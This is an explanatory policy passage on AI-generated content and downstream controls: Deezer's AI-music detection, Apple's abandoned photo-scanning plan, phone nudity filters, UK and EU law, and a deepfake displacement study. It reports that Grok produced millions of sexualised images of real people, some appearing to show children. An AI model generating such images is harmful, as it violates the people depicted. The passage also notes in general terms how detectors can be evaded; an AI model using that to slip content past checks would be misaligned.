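A platform can look for AI-made content itself, even if generators don't mark their output. The French music service Deezer runs a classifier on everything people upload to find AI-made tracks, and since June 2025 it has shown listeners a label on albums that contain them. In January 2026 it reported receiving about 60,000 fully AI-made tracks a day, roughly 39% of its daily uploads. Deezer also keeps these tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists.

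Deezer's main concern is fraud. People upload large numbers of AI-made tracks and use software to play them repeatedly, which earns royalties that would otherwise go to other musicians. Deezer estimated that 85% of plays of AI-made tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. The people doing this would not want to mark their music as AI-made, so a system based on voluntary marks would miss much of what Deezer most wants to find.

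The classifier works because generators leave faint traces in the sound that listeners don't notice. In research published in 2025, Darius Afchar and two colleagues at Deezer trained classifiers on real music and on copies of it passed through the kind of software AI generators use to produce audio. The best accuracy was 99.8%, but the researchers cautioned that performance could fall sharply when somebody altered the audio or when a track came from a type of generator not in the training data.

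Even a very accurate classifier makes mistakes at this scale. Deezer's January 2026 figures imply about 94,000 uploads a day that it did not identify as fully AI-made. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of that many human recordings, nearly 190 tracks a day would get a false label and lose their place in recommendations. The 0.2% is only an illustration, because a test accuracy of 99.8% does not separate errors on human music from errors on AI-made music. A way to appeal would matter more to a musician who depends on recommendations than the detector's average accuracy.

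AI-made music is probably easier to label than AI-made pictures. A small number of companies make most of the popular music generators, so Deezer can collect examples from each and retrain its classifier when a new version appears. Image platforms face many more generators, including altered open-weight models, and their users often crop, compress and filter what they post. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that social media platforms had not widely deployed tools for detecting manipulated pictures. Deezer's task is also narrower than checking news pictures, because it looks for tracks that AI made entirely. Labeling a song with a human singer and an AI-made drum part as wholly artificial would be as misleading as labeling a retouched photograph that way.

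## What does checking cost other users? Nudity detection and scanning on phones

A check inside a phone examines pictures that the owner may never have meant anyone else to see, whereas a musician whose song gets a wrong label on Deezer has at least chosen to publish it. Even a correct check takes away some privacy, and a mistake can block a family photograph.

Checking burdens other users much more when a phone reports its owner than when it only blurs a picture. In August 2021 Apple announced a system for reporting people who stored images of child abuse, and another for warning children about nudity. It abandoned the reporting system and kept a milder version of the warning system.

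### Apple's plan to match photos against a list

The reporting system would have compared photos on iPhones with known abuse images listed by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that runs the CyberTipline. It was a form of client-side scanning because the phone would have begun the comparison just before uploading a photo to iCloud, Apple's storage service.

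*Apple's CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021) describes how a program called NeuralHash would compute a perceptual hash of each photo. The phone would compare the hash with a scrambled copy of the list, which the owner couldn't read, and attach an encrypted "safety voucher" to the upload.

Apple could not read the vouchers of someone who had only a few matches. Each matching photo supplied one piece of a key, and Apple needed a minimum number of pieces to reconstruct it. Apple expected to start with a minimum of 30, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). The method is much like hiding the key in a curve. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, but this curve takes 30, so someone with 29 points has no idea what the key is.

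Above the threshold, Apple would check the pictures against the list again with a second, independent hash. The security blog Educated Guesswork explains that this was meant to catch innocent pictures that somebody had altered to produce false matches. A person would then look at a reduced version of each picture before Apple reported anyone.

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a threshold of 30 matches helps. Suppose an innocent photo has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, and every account holds 10,000 photos. The average account then has one false match, and about 63% of accounts have at least one. But if the mistakes are independent, the chance that an account reaches 30 is far below one in a trillion. Real mistakes are not fully independent, since twenty similar pictures of one scene may all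 produce false matches.

The system checked photos against a list of known abuse images, so it would have missed a newly generated one. It would also have missed any photo that the owner kept out of iCloud.

### The objections, and Apple's withdrawal

Hal Abelson and thirteen other computer security researchers, including Schneier, responded in October 2021 with *Bugs in Our Pockets*. They argued that client-side scanning would create serious security and privacy risks for everyone, and that it was uncertain how much it would help the police.

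End-to-end encryption protects a message while it travels between two devices. Scanning software on the phone can read the message before it is encrypted, so encryption no longer keeps it private from whoever controls the software. Abelson and colleagues also pointed out that anyone can study a detector that is on every phone. Some people would use that knowledge to get forbidden pictures past it, and others could make harmless pictures that trigger it. The scanning software would be a new target for attackers because it has access to private data.

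Apple's threshold and human review guarded well against mistakes. They did much less to address the worry that a government would demand additions to the list, because phone owners could not read the scrambled copy to see what was on it. Apple said it would refuse such demands, but owners would have had to rely on that promise.

In December 2022 Apple abandoned the plan, as MacRumors' *Apple Expanding iPhone's Communication Safety Feature to More Countries* (2023) recalls.

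### Nudity detection that reports to nobody

The other system, Communication Safety, uses a classifier to look for nudity in pictures that children send or receive, whether a camera or an AI model produced them.

Apple originally planned to alert parents when a young child chose to view or send a nude image. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* warned that the filter would probably affect LGBTQ+ children most and might reveal their sexuality to abusive parents. Apple released the feature without the alerts.

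The phone now blurs the picture, shows a warning and offers the child ways to get help. If a parent has set a passcode, a child under 13 can't view the picture until the parent enters the passcode. An older child can continue after the warnings. The phone analyzes the picture itself, and Apple says it receives neither the picture nor any sign that the phone detected nudity. Apple receives the picture for review only if the child chooses to report the sender.

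Apple turns the feature on by default for users under 18, and parents can turn it off. It covers Apple's own messaging and video calls, shared albums and some other companies' apps. In June Apple (2026) announced that the feature, which was built to detect nudity, would also detect gore and violence, though families can still refuse it.

Google's equivalent, Sensitive Content Warnings, blurs nude images in the Google Messages app. It doesn't cover video, according to Malwarebytes' *Children’s phones must block nude images by September, UK says* (2026).

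HarmBlock, from the British company SafeToNet, blocks nude content instead of blurring it, and stops the camera from taking a nude picture of a child. Since 2025, the manufacturer HMD has sold the Fuse, a phone with HarmBlock built in. A parent who buys one has chosen the restriction, which makes it easier to justify than putting the same software in every phone. HarmBlock works only on Android. Its code is not public, so outsiders can't easily check what it scans for.

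### Britain moves from encouragement to legislation

In December 2025 the British government set a goal of making it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images on their devices. The goal was part of a strategy on violence against women and girls, which also included a promise to ban "nudification" apps, which generate fake nudes of real people. At that stage, officials planned only to "encourage" Apple and Google to build in nudity detection, according to a Financial Times report summarised in MacRumors' *Apple Child Safety Features*.

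On 8 June 2026, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave the companies three months to act. The UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* threatened legislation with fines, and possibly criminal liability for executives. The government's main complaint was that existing protections covered too little. Apple had recently introduced age checks in Britain and switched on its protections for anyone not verified as an adult, but its nudity detection still didn't apply to the camera, search or other companies' messaging services.

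Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told the House of Commons on 8 September that Apple and Google had found ways to make it harder for children to share nude images, and that there had been progress towards blocking the images instead of blurring them. According to *Online Safety* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of debates, she called this a step in the right direction but said it did "not meet the scale of this crisis". She promised legislation as soon as possible, but said the government would reconsider if the companies acted first.

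According to the UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, the law should make phones block nude images in every feature, including the camera and other companies' apps. The filter would be on by default, and only adults who had verified their age could take, view or send such images.

In October, 106 members of parliament urged the companies not to wait for the law, in a letter published with *MPs demand action from Big Tech* (2026), a statement by the children's charity NSPCC. A cross-party group then asked for much more. It is led by Lord Nash, a Conservative, and Jess Phillips, a Labour MP who resigned as a minister in May partly over the government's hesitation about device controls. Bergmann's *Großbritannien* (2026) reports that they want every phone and tablet to detect and obscure sexual images of children, whatever the user's age. Their proposal explicitly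 includes AI-made images and would require manufacturers to add the filter to existing devices through a compulsory update.

On 1 December, Nandy said the government was considering such a requirement (Lynch, 2026, *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones*). There was still no public sign that ministers had introduced a bill for either version.

| System or proposal | Whose devices | What it looks for | What the device does |
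|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's 2021 plan, abandoned | People who store photos in iCloud | Known images of child abuse | Enables a report after 30 matches and human review |
| Communication Safety | Children, unless a parent turns it off | Nudity, gore and violence | Blurs and warns |
| British government, September 2026 | Everyone not verified as an adult | All nudity | Blocks |
| Nash and Phillips, November 2026 | Everyone | Sexual images of children | Obscures and blocks |

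### What a filter could prevent

The strongest evidence for the government's plan concerns pictures that children take of themselves, often because someone has groomed or blackmailed them. IWF's *On-device nudity detection has ‘powerful role to play’* (2026) calls these images "self-generated", but stresses that the term is misleading and the children are not to blame. If the camera blocked such a picture, an abuser would never have it to share or use for blackmail.

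In 2025 the IWF confirmed abuse material in 311,610 reports. Of those reports, 85% contained at least one self-generated image or video, but 25% of the images and 45% of the videos were themselves self-generated. The difference between counting reports and counting images is easy to miss. Nandy told the Commons that 91% of the images were self-generated, in a passage that Hansard has since marked with a correction. The government's press releases instead apply that figure to reports from 2024.

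Giving every child in the world a phone that could not take such pictures might therefore have prevented about a quarter of the images and just under half of the videos. A British law would reach only British phones, but the IWF counted more than 140,000 self-generated images and videos in 2025, so preventing even a modest share would spare many children.

AI-made images are a small but growing part of the problem. The 140,000 compares with 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos that the IWF identified in the same year. However, the number of AI-made videos rose from 13 to about 3,440. Girls appeared in 98% of the AI-made abuse images and videos from 2024 for which the IWF recorded the subjects' sex, according to its *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed*.

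A nudity filter would stop a schoolboy from viewing a fake nude of a classmate on his phone if the phone treated him as a child, but it would not stop an adult who had verified his age from making the same picture. The classmate's phone could not protect her either, because she posted an ordinary clothed photograph. Malwarebytes warns that criminals increasingly turn such photographs into sexual images to use for extortion. The September plan also would not stop the man in the first section who wants a fake nude of his colleague, because both are adults.

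### How many pictures a filter would wrongly stop

Few accuracy figures are public. Apple's description of Communication Safety gives no error rate. In its June announcement, the government presented HarmBlock as proof that blocking was achievable and quoted SafeToNet's chairman saying much the same, but it included no test results.

Lord Nash did give figures in March, when he proposed a filter for all phones as an amendment to another bill. He told the House of Lords that the difficulty lay in reaching 99% accuracy with fewer than 1% false positives, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Those figures were targets, not test results. He withdrew the amendment after a minister promised more work on whether the technology was feasible.

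Even a 1% false positive rate would mean many mistakes, as with 3D printers. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 of a million images are forbidden, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would rightly stop 950 images and wrongly stop 9,990, so only about 9% of the images it stopped would be forbidden.

If a share *p* of all images is forbidden, and the classifier catches a share *t* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of its flags that are correct is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table keeps *t* at 95% and varies *p* and *f*.

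| Forbidden images per million | Lawful images wrongly flagged | Rightly stopped | Wrongly stopped | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

Catching more of the forbidden images would barely change the first row. Even with a perfect catch rate, the classifier would stop 9,990 lawful images along with the 1,000 forbidden ones. Making fewer mistakes on lawful images would help much more, as would using the filter only where forbidden images are common. That favours a filter for a child who is talking to a stranger over one for every adult's holiday album, where sexual images of children are presumably very rare.

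At a rate of 1%, an owner with 10,000 pictures would have about 100 wrongly blocked on average. Parents of toddlers would probably have far more than people who photograph landscapes.

If the phone only blurs the pictures it flags and lets owners reveal them with a tap, each of the 9,990 lawful pictures blurred by mistake delays its owner by a few seconds. If the phone reports them instead, someone has to look at other people's private photographs. At two minutes each, the 10,940 flagged pictures in the example would take about 365 hours to review, and most of that time would be spent on innocent people's pictures.

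According to Bergmann, almost half of the roughly 206,000 tips that German police received from the United States in 2024 were not criminally relevant. This shows how much work imperfect reports can create. It is not the error rate of a phone filter, since the tips came from companies' existing checks, and a picture can be correctly identified yet lawful in Germany.

Apple's 2021 plan kept mistakes rare by waiting for 30 matches. A filter can't wait, because it has to classify even the first picture before the child sends it. So the British plans need a much more accurate judgement about each picture, although they avoid the worst consequence of a mistake, a false report.

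### Consent, age and other facts that the picture does not show

The government has made the judgement simpler for children's phones by forbidding all nudity. The filter only has to recognise nudity, and doesn't need to determine how old the person in the picture is or whether they consented.

The simple rule would also block some legitimate pictures. Apple and Google raised the example of a picture sent to a doctor, according to The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images*, and holiday photos were another concern. A 17-year-old with a rash may have a good reason to take a picture that the camera would block. TidBITS's *Communication Safety Requires a Screen Time Password in Latest Systems* (2024) points out that families also differ in their attitudes to non-sexual nudity. Apple's present system lets a parent overrule the filter in such cases, but under the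 government's principles only a verified adult could take, view or send the picture.

A filter for everyone's phone has a harder task. Adults may lawfully take and exchange nude pictures of adults, so the filter would have to estimate the age of the person shown. Nash conceded that it can be difficult to tell a 16- or 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, and suggested that the government might start with younger children, since at least half of abused children are under 13.

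Suppose, for example, that a program's age estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. If it blocks nude pictures of anyone it estimates to be under 18, it will miss about 31% of pictures of people who have just turned 17 and wrongly block about 31% of pictures of people who have just turned 19. If the cut-off is lowered to 15, it will wrongly block only about 2% of pictures of the 19-year-olds but miss about 84% of pictures of the 17-year-olds. A better program would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but people don't look reliably different once they turn 18.

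The person in an AI-made picture may not exist, and so may have no true age. British law already covers "pseudo-photographs" that give the impression of showing a child, and Nash's amendment included them. A classifier could be trained to detect that impression, but people will disagree about borderline cases, and the phone has to classify them without a person to review them.

### What the age check asks of adults

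Under the September plan, an adult who wants an unfiltered phone has to prove their age. Malwarebytes reports that Apple's checks can use government identification or payment information, depending on the region. This may take many people a few minutes, but someone who has no suitable document or doesn't want to link their identity to their phone would be left with a phone restricted as if they were a child.

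Children could still borrow a parent's unlocked phone. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that parents who hand down an old phone would only need to reset it to turn the filter on (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Resetting a phone is easy, but some parents will forget, and no age check can help once a verified adult has passed the phone to someone else.

Nudity warnings also don't work on some older devices. *Scanning the Screen*, from the policy newsletter privacyx, cites estimates that about 10% of Apple's devices worldwide lack the software version needed for its nudity warnings, and that about 5% of Android devices are too old for Google's. The government wants to cover existing phones as well as new ones, but this may be impossible for phones that no longer receive updates.

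Not every country puts the burden on adults. From December 2027, a German law will require Apple, Google and Microsoft to offer a child mode that can be switched on with one button, according to heise online's *Britain wants to force Apple and Google to block nude photos*. Parents will have to remember to turn it on, whereas the British government wants to protect children even if their parents do nothing. Separately, phone companies and app makers disagree about who should carry out the age checks.

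### How much of the privacy objection remains

A filter that doesn't report its findings to anyone avoids several objections to Apple's 2021 plan. It doesn't expose anyone to a false accusation, and no company employee looks at the pictures. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called client-side scanning "the least evil approach" in comments reported by The Next Web, but said it creates an infrastructure for scanning messages.

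The messaging service Signal makes that second point more forcefully. In a statement quoted by Malwarebytes, it called on-device processing "cold comfort" because a government would decide what the software looked for. As with other device controls, the concern is that the filter will later cover political or other lawful content. Nash's amendment tried to limit part of this risk by forbidding the software to send any data off the device or identify the user. This would prevent reporting, but a later government could still change what the phone blocked.

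Big Brother Watch's *BBC* (2026), a statement from a British civil-liberties group, adds that technology companies might use private images to train commercial AI. The proposals don't call for this, and the government has said that companies must not collect any data. But Malwarebytes sees a practical difficulty with that promise, because companies will want records of what the filter did if executives can face penalties when it fails. They could probably keep records of software versions and test results without storing anyone's pictures, but the law would need to define what counts as sufficient proof.

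Big Brother Watch also objects that the software would do nothing to bring abusers to justice, and it would prefer better-funded police work. The objection is true of a filter that protects privacy by reporting to nobody. A system that helped the police identify offenders would have to send them information about phone owners, including some innocent ones. The IWF answers that preventing a picture is worthwhile even if nobody is arrested, and it wants device checks alongside other measures.

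The two British proposals differ most in how much freedom they leave adults. Under the September plan, a verified adult can switch the filter off, so the lasting burden on an ordinary user is the age check. The Nash and Phillips filter would stay on for everyone. Nash's March amendment required the software to be "tamper-proof", which would mean restricting what owners can install or change on their phones. That is a much larger demand on owners of general-purpose devices than a warning on a child's phone. The government was considering it before it had introduced the bill for children.

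## Do downstream controls add to the model maker's duties or replace them?

The British plans would make Apple and Google filter pictures on phones, including fakes that other companies' models produced. Once phones and platforms do this filtering, governments may put less pressure on model makers, or they may regulate both.

If downstream controls are displacing the model maker's responsibility, laws will weaken the model maker's duties as they add downstream ones, companies will put less effort into safeguards at the model, or the costs of harmful output will move to people who didn't build the model. If downstream controls complement those at the model, laws and companies will add them and keep the model's safeguards. Costs can move even when every duty stays in place, so duties and costs need to be checked separately. A law that covers only platforms isn't enough to show displacement,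 because model makers may have had no duty to lose.

### Grok and X

When Grok began editing photographs to undress people in late December 2025, the corporate group that controlled both Grok and X had almost all the information that is usually split between companies. It could have stopped the pictures at the model or on the platform, but for more than a week it did not do either effectively.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Grok did so in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared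 to show children. Its researchers used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time, then scaled up the result.

The estimate for all sexualised images rests on about 13,000 pictures in the sample, so chance can't have changed it much. The figure for children, 0.5% of Grok's images, is less certain. It implies only about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could make it 20% too high or too low. "Sexualised" is also a much wider category than "illegal". For example, many users asked Grok to put women in bikinis.

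X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, then restricted it further on 14 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app would still undress real people after that.

Three US senators also asked Apple and Google to drop the X and Grok apps from their app stores, in a letter quoted in *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office. Apple replied on 30 January that it had found both apps in breach of its rules and had demanded a plan for moderating content, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok had not, so it rejected Grok's update and warned that it might remove the app, according to the reply as quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok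 from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The developer, xAI, made further changes, and Apple left Grok in the store.

Apple used its control over distribution to make a developer change a generator, rather than checking pictures itself, so a downstream company strengthened a model-side safeguard instead of replacing it. It is unclear how much of the change was due to Apple, because several governments were also pressing the same group, and Indonesia and Malaysia had announced blocks on Grok. Apple made its threat privately, and the public learned of it only when NBC News obtained the letter. A duty that depends on a store's private decisions can easily be dropped once public attention fades.

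### What British law could reach

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It was investigating X in its role as a platform, where X has to assess the risk of illegal images spreading and take them down quickly. In a 3 February update, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

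The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. It doesn't cover a chatbot if users can't interact with each other through it, it doesn't search the web for its answers, and it can't generate pornography. Even when the act covers a chatbot, it generally doesn't cover a picture the chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless the picture is pornographic or other users can see it. For pornographic pictures, the act requires age checks to keep children out, which don't protect the woman shown in the picture.

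Suppose a man in London makes a fake nude of a colleague in the standalone app and then posts it on X. The act requires X to deal with the picture. The man may have committed a crime by sharing it and, since 6 February 2026, by making it or asking for it. But the act does not require the company that generated the picture to prevent it. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, may be able to fill part of this gap. It is investigating whether xAI and X had adequate safeguards against generating such images from people's personal data.

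Parliament did not create this gap by shifting a duty from model makers to platforms, because it had never given model makers that duty. The result for the victim is the same as if it had, and a government that has already legislated for platforms may feel less urgency about regulating the generator. In this case the opposite seems to have happened. The government said it would look at how to regulate chatbots, and it had already promised to ban nudification apps while it was pressing phone companies to add filters.

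Ofcom's platform investigation was still open nine months after it began, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a separate weakness in its age checks for pornography. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but had not yet issued a provisional finding.

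### How the EU divided the duties

The EU already regulated large platforms through the Digital Services Act (DSA), and the European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January. EU legislators then added a duty at the model level. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not ban AI tools for making sexual images. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December.

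The rule covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider, meaning a company that puts an AI system on the market, breaks the rule if it intends the system to produce such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the rule only by using an AI system for the purpose of making such material.

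The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which explain how to read the law, list possible safeguards, including the usual model-side ones and a system for acting on reports from the public. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. Under the recitals, a provider that intends its system to make intimate pictures of real people should also build in a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown.

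The ban covers images of adults only if they show exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so many of the bikini pictures that Grok made would be lawful under it. Under the recitals, providers should expect people to get round safeguards "without significant technical modification". Retraining an open-weight model to remove its safeguards would probably count as a significant modification, in which case the original maker would not have to prevent it. Anyone who then offered the altered model as a nudification tool would still break the ban. What a provider must do about misuse after release also depends on how it distributed the system. This is reasonable, since nobody can recall a downloaded file, but it means that makers have the fewest duties when they have given up the most control.

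The EU also kept working on distribution. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* records that, on the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps from users. In the same announcement, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that removing content after the harm is done was "not nearly enough", which is essentially the argument from harm at creation. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, as Grok is on X, the Commission can enforce both the AI rules and the platform rules, so the company can't escape enforcement by blaming the failure on another part of its business.

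The ban has applied for only a few days, so it is too early to judge its effect. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. Vergnolle asks in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) whether Europe needed another AI rule or better enforcement of existing ones. The question is fair, because the DSA was already in force when Grok produced its images. But enforcing the DSA would mainly have affected X. The standalone Grok app and the nudification websites would have needed other measures.

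*The AI Omnibus* (2026), from the European digital-rights network EDRi, calls the amending law "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". The law postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, which reduces what AI companies have to do now. Legislators justified the delay by the late arrival of technical standards, not by anything that phones or platforms had taken over, so it isn't evidence that downstream controls replaced the companies' duties.

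### Four kinds of law compared

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act takes nearly the opposite approach. It sets the 48-hour removal rule for platforms and makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, but it has no rule for the company whose model made the image.

| Law | Duty of the generator's maker or host | Duties of others |
|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban, from December 2026 | Not to offer systems intended for such images, or systems that foreseeably make them without adequate safeguards | Users must not make the images; the DSA separately covers platforms and app stores |
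| TAKE IT DOWN Act, US, 2025 | None | People must not publish the images; platforms must remove them after a report |
| AB 853, California, mostly from January 2027 | To add the disclosures that California requires | Large platforms must show provenance data; model-sharing sites must not knowingly offer generators without the disclosures |
| 3D printer laws, New York and California, 2026 | None | Sellers must not offer printers without a check for gun parts, if blocking proves feasible |

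None of these laws removes a duty that model makers already had. The EU and California put duties on both generators and distributors. The 3D printer laws offer little evidence about AI companies, because they apply to all designs and don't target AI models. The laws therefore give some support to the view that downstream controls add to model makers' duties, but they are few and recent, and the table would not show a legislature that dropped a planned model-side duty because it already had a downstream one.

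Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the victim has to find the picture and report it, and the platform has to run a system for handling reports. The company that generated the picture contributes to neither. Victims already had to search for pictures before the act, often without any right to a quick answer, and the act leaves that burden with them.

### Where people went after a deepfake site closed

If downstream controls suppressed forbidden pictures well, it might not matter much that they replaced model-side ones. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened after two downstream pressures came within a week of each other. The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, and the president was almost certain to sign it. On 5 May the deepfake site MrDeepfakes shut down, saying that an important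 service provider had permanently withdrawn. Nobody has confirmed that the act was the reason.

The researchers tracked weekly activity from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan and two other sites, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them. To estimate what would have happened without the two events, they used a method called synthetic control. For each deepfake section, they combined the same site's other pornographic sections into a weighted mix whose activity had closely matched that section's before the events. They treated any later gap between the deepfake section and the mix as the effect of the events.

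They tested each gap by repeating the calculation for the other sections, as if the events had targeted them instead. If the effect is real, the deepfake section should diverge more than nearly all the others, relative to how well the mix fitted before the events. The deepfake section ranked first in three cases.

| Section | Average extra posts a week | Chance of ranking first by luck |
|---|---|---|
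| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 | 1 in 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 | 1 in 51 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | 1 in 10 |

The number of new contributors also rose on Websites A and B. Two other sections of Website B, for fakes and for celebrities, showed no significant change. Most posts on 4chan are requests for pictures. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from the request board and judged that 86% asked for AI-made or edited sexual images of real people, often described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.

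Gains elsewhere kept the total from falling only if they matched the posts that MrDeepfakes would have received. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, MrDeepfakes received around 130 posts a week (48,734 over about seven years), and Website A alone gained more than five times as many. MrDeepfakes may have been busier near the end, and posts on different sites are not equivalent, but it is hard to see a large net reduction in these numbers.

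It is more certain that activity did not fall than that the law and the closure increased it. Activity on Website A began to rise in mid-March, well before the House vote and about when British platforms had to complete their first assessments of illegal content. 4chan was offline for eleven days in April. AI tools were also improving, which would raise activity in deepfake sections without affecting the ordinary pornography used for comparison.

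The study also doesn't test the act's main downstream control, the requirement that platforms remove reported images within 48 hours, because it didn't take effect until May 2026, eight months after the data end. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of removals on the sites they watched. Their results show that a new law and the loss of one large site did not deter people who had other sites to use. Repeating the study with data from late 2026 could show whether the removal requirement works better, at least on sites that obey the law.

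One example suggests that downstream and upstream controls are complementary. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that CivitAI, a site for sharing image models that has long been associated with sexual deepfakes, changed its policies because it expected more scrutiny. A law aimed at publication influenced a company much closer to the model, much as Apple's threat influenced xAI.

### The dispute over who checks ages

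Companies sometimes try to move a duty to another layer. The best-known recent case concerns users' ages rather than AI output. In November 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, called for a US law requiring app stores to get a parent's approval before anyone under 16 downloads an app. Meta argued that parents could then deal with one system instead of a separate one for every app.

Apple and Google, which run the two main app stores, disagreed. Apple argued in early 2025 that checking ages in the store would mean collecting sensitive information from everybody, including people who only wanted a weather app, even though relatively few apps need to know a user's age. Google accused Meta and other companies of trying to offload their own responsibilities onto app stores.

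Both sides have a reasonable argument for a check that somebody else would have to run. A single check in the app store saves parents effort, while a check in the app limits how many companies handle identity documents for people who never visit a risky service. To choose between them, legislators need to compare how many people each option would check, how much data it would collect and how many children it would miss.

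In March 2025, Utah passed the first state law requiring app stores to check users' ages. Developers still have a duty under the law, because they must use the age information they receive from the store. But the law protects a developer that relied on that information in good faith, even if it was wrong. This protection is called a safe harbour, and if downstream controls were replacing model makers' duties, the change would be easiest to recognise in AI law in this form. For example, a rule that excused a model's host from filtering sexual images because phones have nudity detectors would directly weaken the host's duty. None of the laws in the table above contains such a rule for model makers.

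### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Lawyers and economists have a standard approach to such disputes, the least-cost-avoider principle, which puts responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed it in his work on accidents. If a railway can prevent a collision with a £1,000 signal and drivers could prevent it only by spending £50,000 between them, the railway should be liable, because it will then buy the signal. Narayanan and Kapoor use the principle in *AI safety is not a model property* to support their proposed monitoring duty for hosts.

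Comparing controls means counting the harm that remains as well as the money spent. Suppose fake nudes cause 100 units of harm. A host can prevent 60% of the harm from its own model at a cost of 10, and a platform can prevent half of what reaches it at a cost of 15. If the host prevents a share *a* of all the harm and the platform a share *b* of the rest, the total is what they spend plus 100(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). These invented numbers illustrate how the answer depends on where the pictures come from.

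| Who acts | Total cost if all fakes come from hosted models | Total cost if 70% come from models without a host |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 |
| Host only | 50 | 92 |
| Platform only | 65 | 65 |
| Host and platform | 45 | 66 |

When all the fakes come from hosted models, the host is the cheapest single party to act, but the total cost is lower still if the platform acts too. A rule that put the duty only on the least-cost avoider would miss that saving. When most fakes come from downloaded models, the platform becomes the cheapest party, and the host's filter costs slightly more than the harm it prevents. The least-cost avoider principle can then support replacing the host's duty with the platform's, since the host could argue with some justification that its filter stops only a small part of the problem.

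That argument is weaker than the table suggests. It depends on people who now use a hosted model not using it more if the filter disappeared, yet Grok's output in a few days shows how much an easy tool in a popular app can add. The figures will also understate the burden of downstream controls if they omit what device owners and victims bear. A filter on every phone may cost the manufacturer little per device while taking privacy and control from millions of owners, and a platform's removal system depends on unpaid work by victims.

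The principle also doesn't settle who should pay. A platform may be the best place to remove a picture even if a model maker profited from the subscription that produced it. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of the costs of harmful uses because they profit from the beneficial ones. They also explain that companies might prefer to treat safety as a property of the model because a developer would then be liable if its safety guarantees failed but could otherwise consider its responsibility finished. It is much harder to divide responsibility when most defences are outside the model, and in 2024 they wrote that the law had no tool for making developers pay their share.

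Under the EU's ban, a provider with poor safeguards can now be fined. But fines apply only to companies that break the rule, so they don't reimburse a school, an employer or a helpline that deals with pictures from a model whose maker complied. Copyright law offers a precedent for charging companies that have broken no rule. Under the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, American manufacturers had to pay a 2% royalty on digital audio recorders, whether or not a particular buyer copied anything. Legislators could charge large hosts of image generators a similar levy and spend it on removal services for victims. The levy would be difficult to collect from the makers of free open-weight models, who may earn nothing from the copies that cause the harm.
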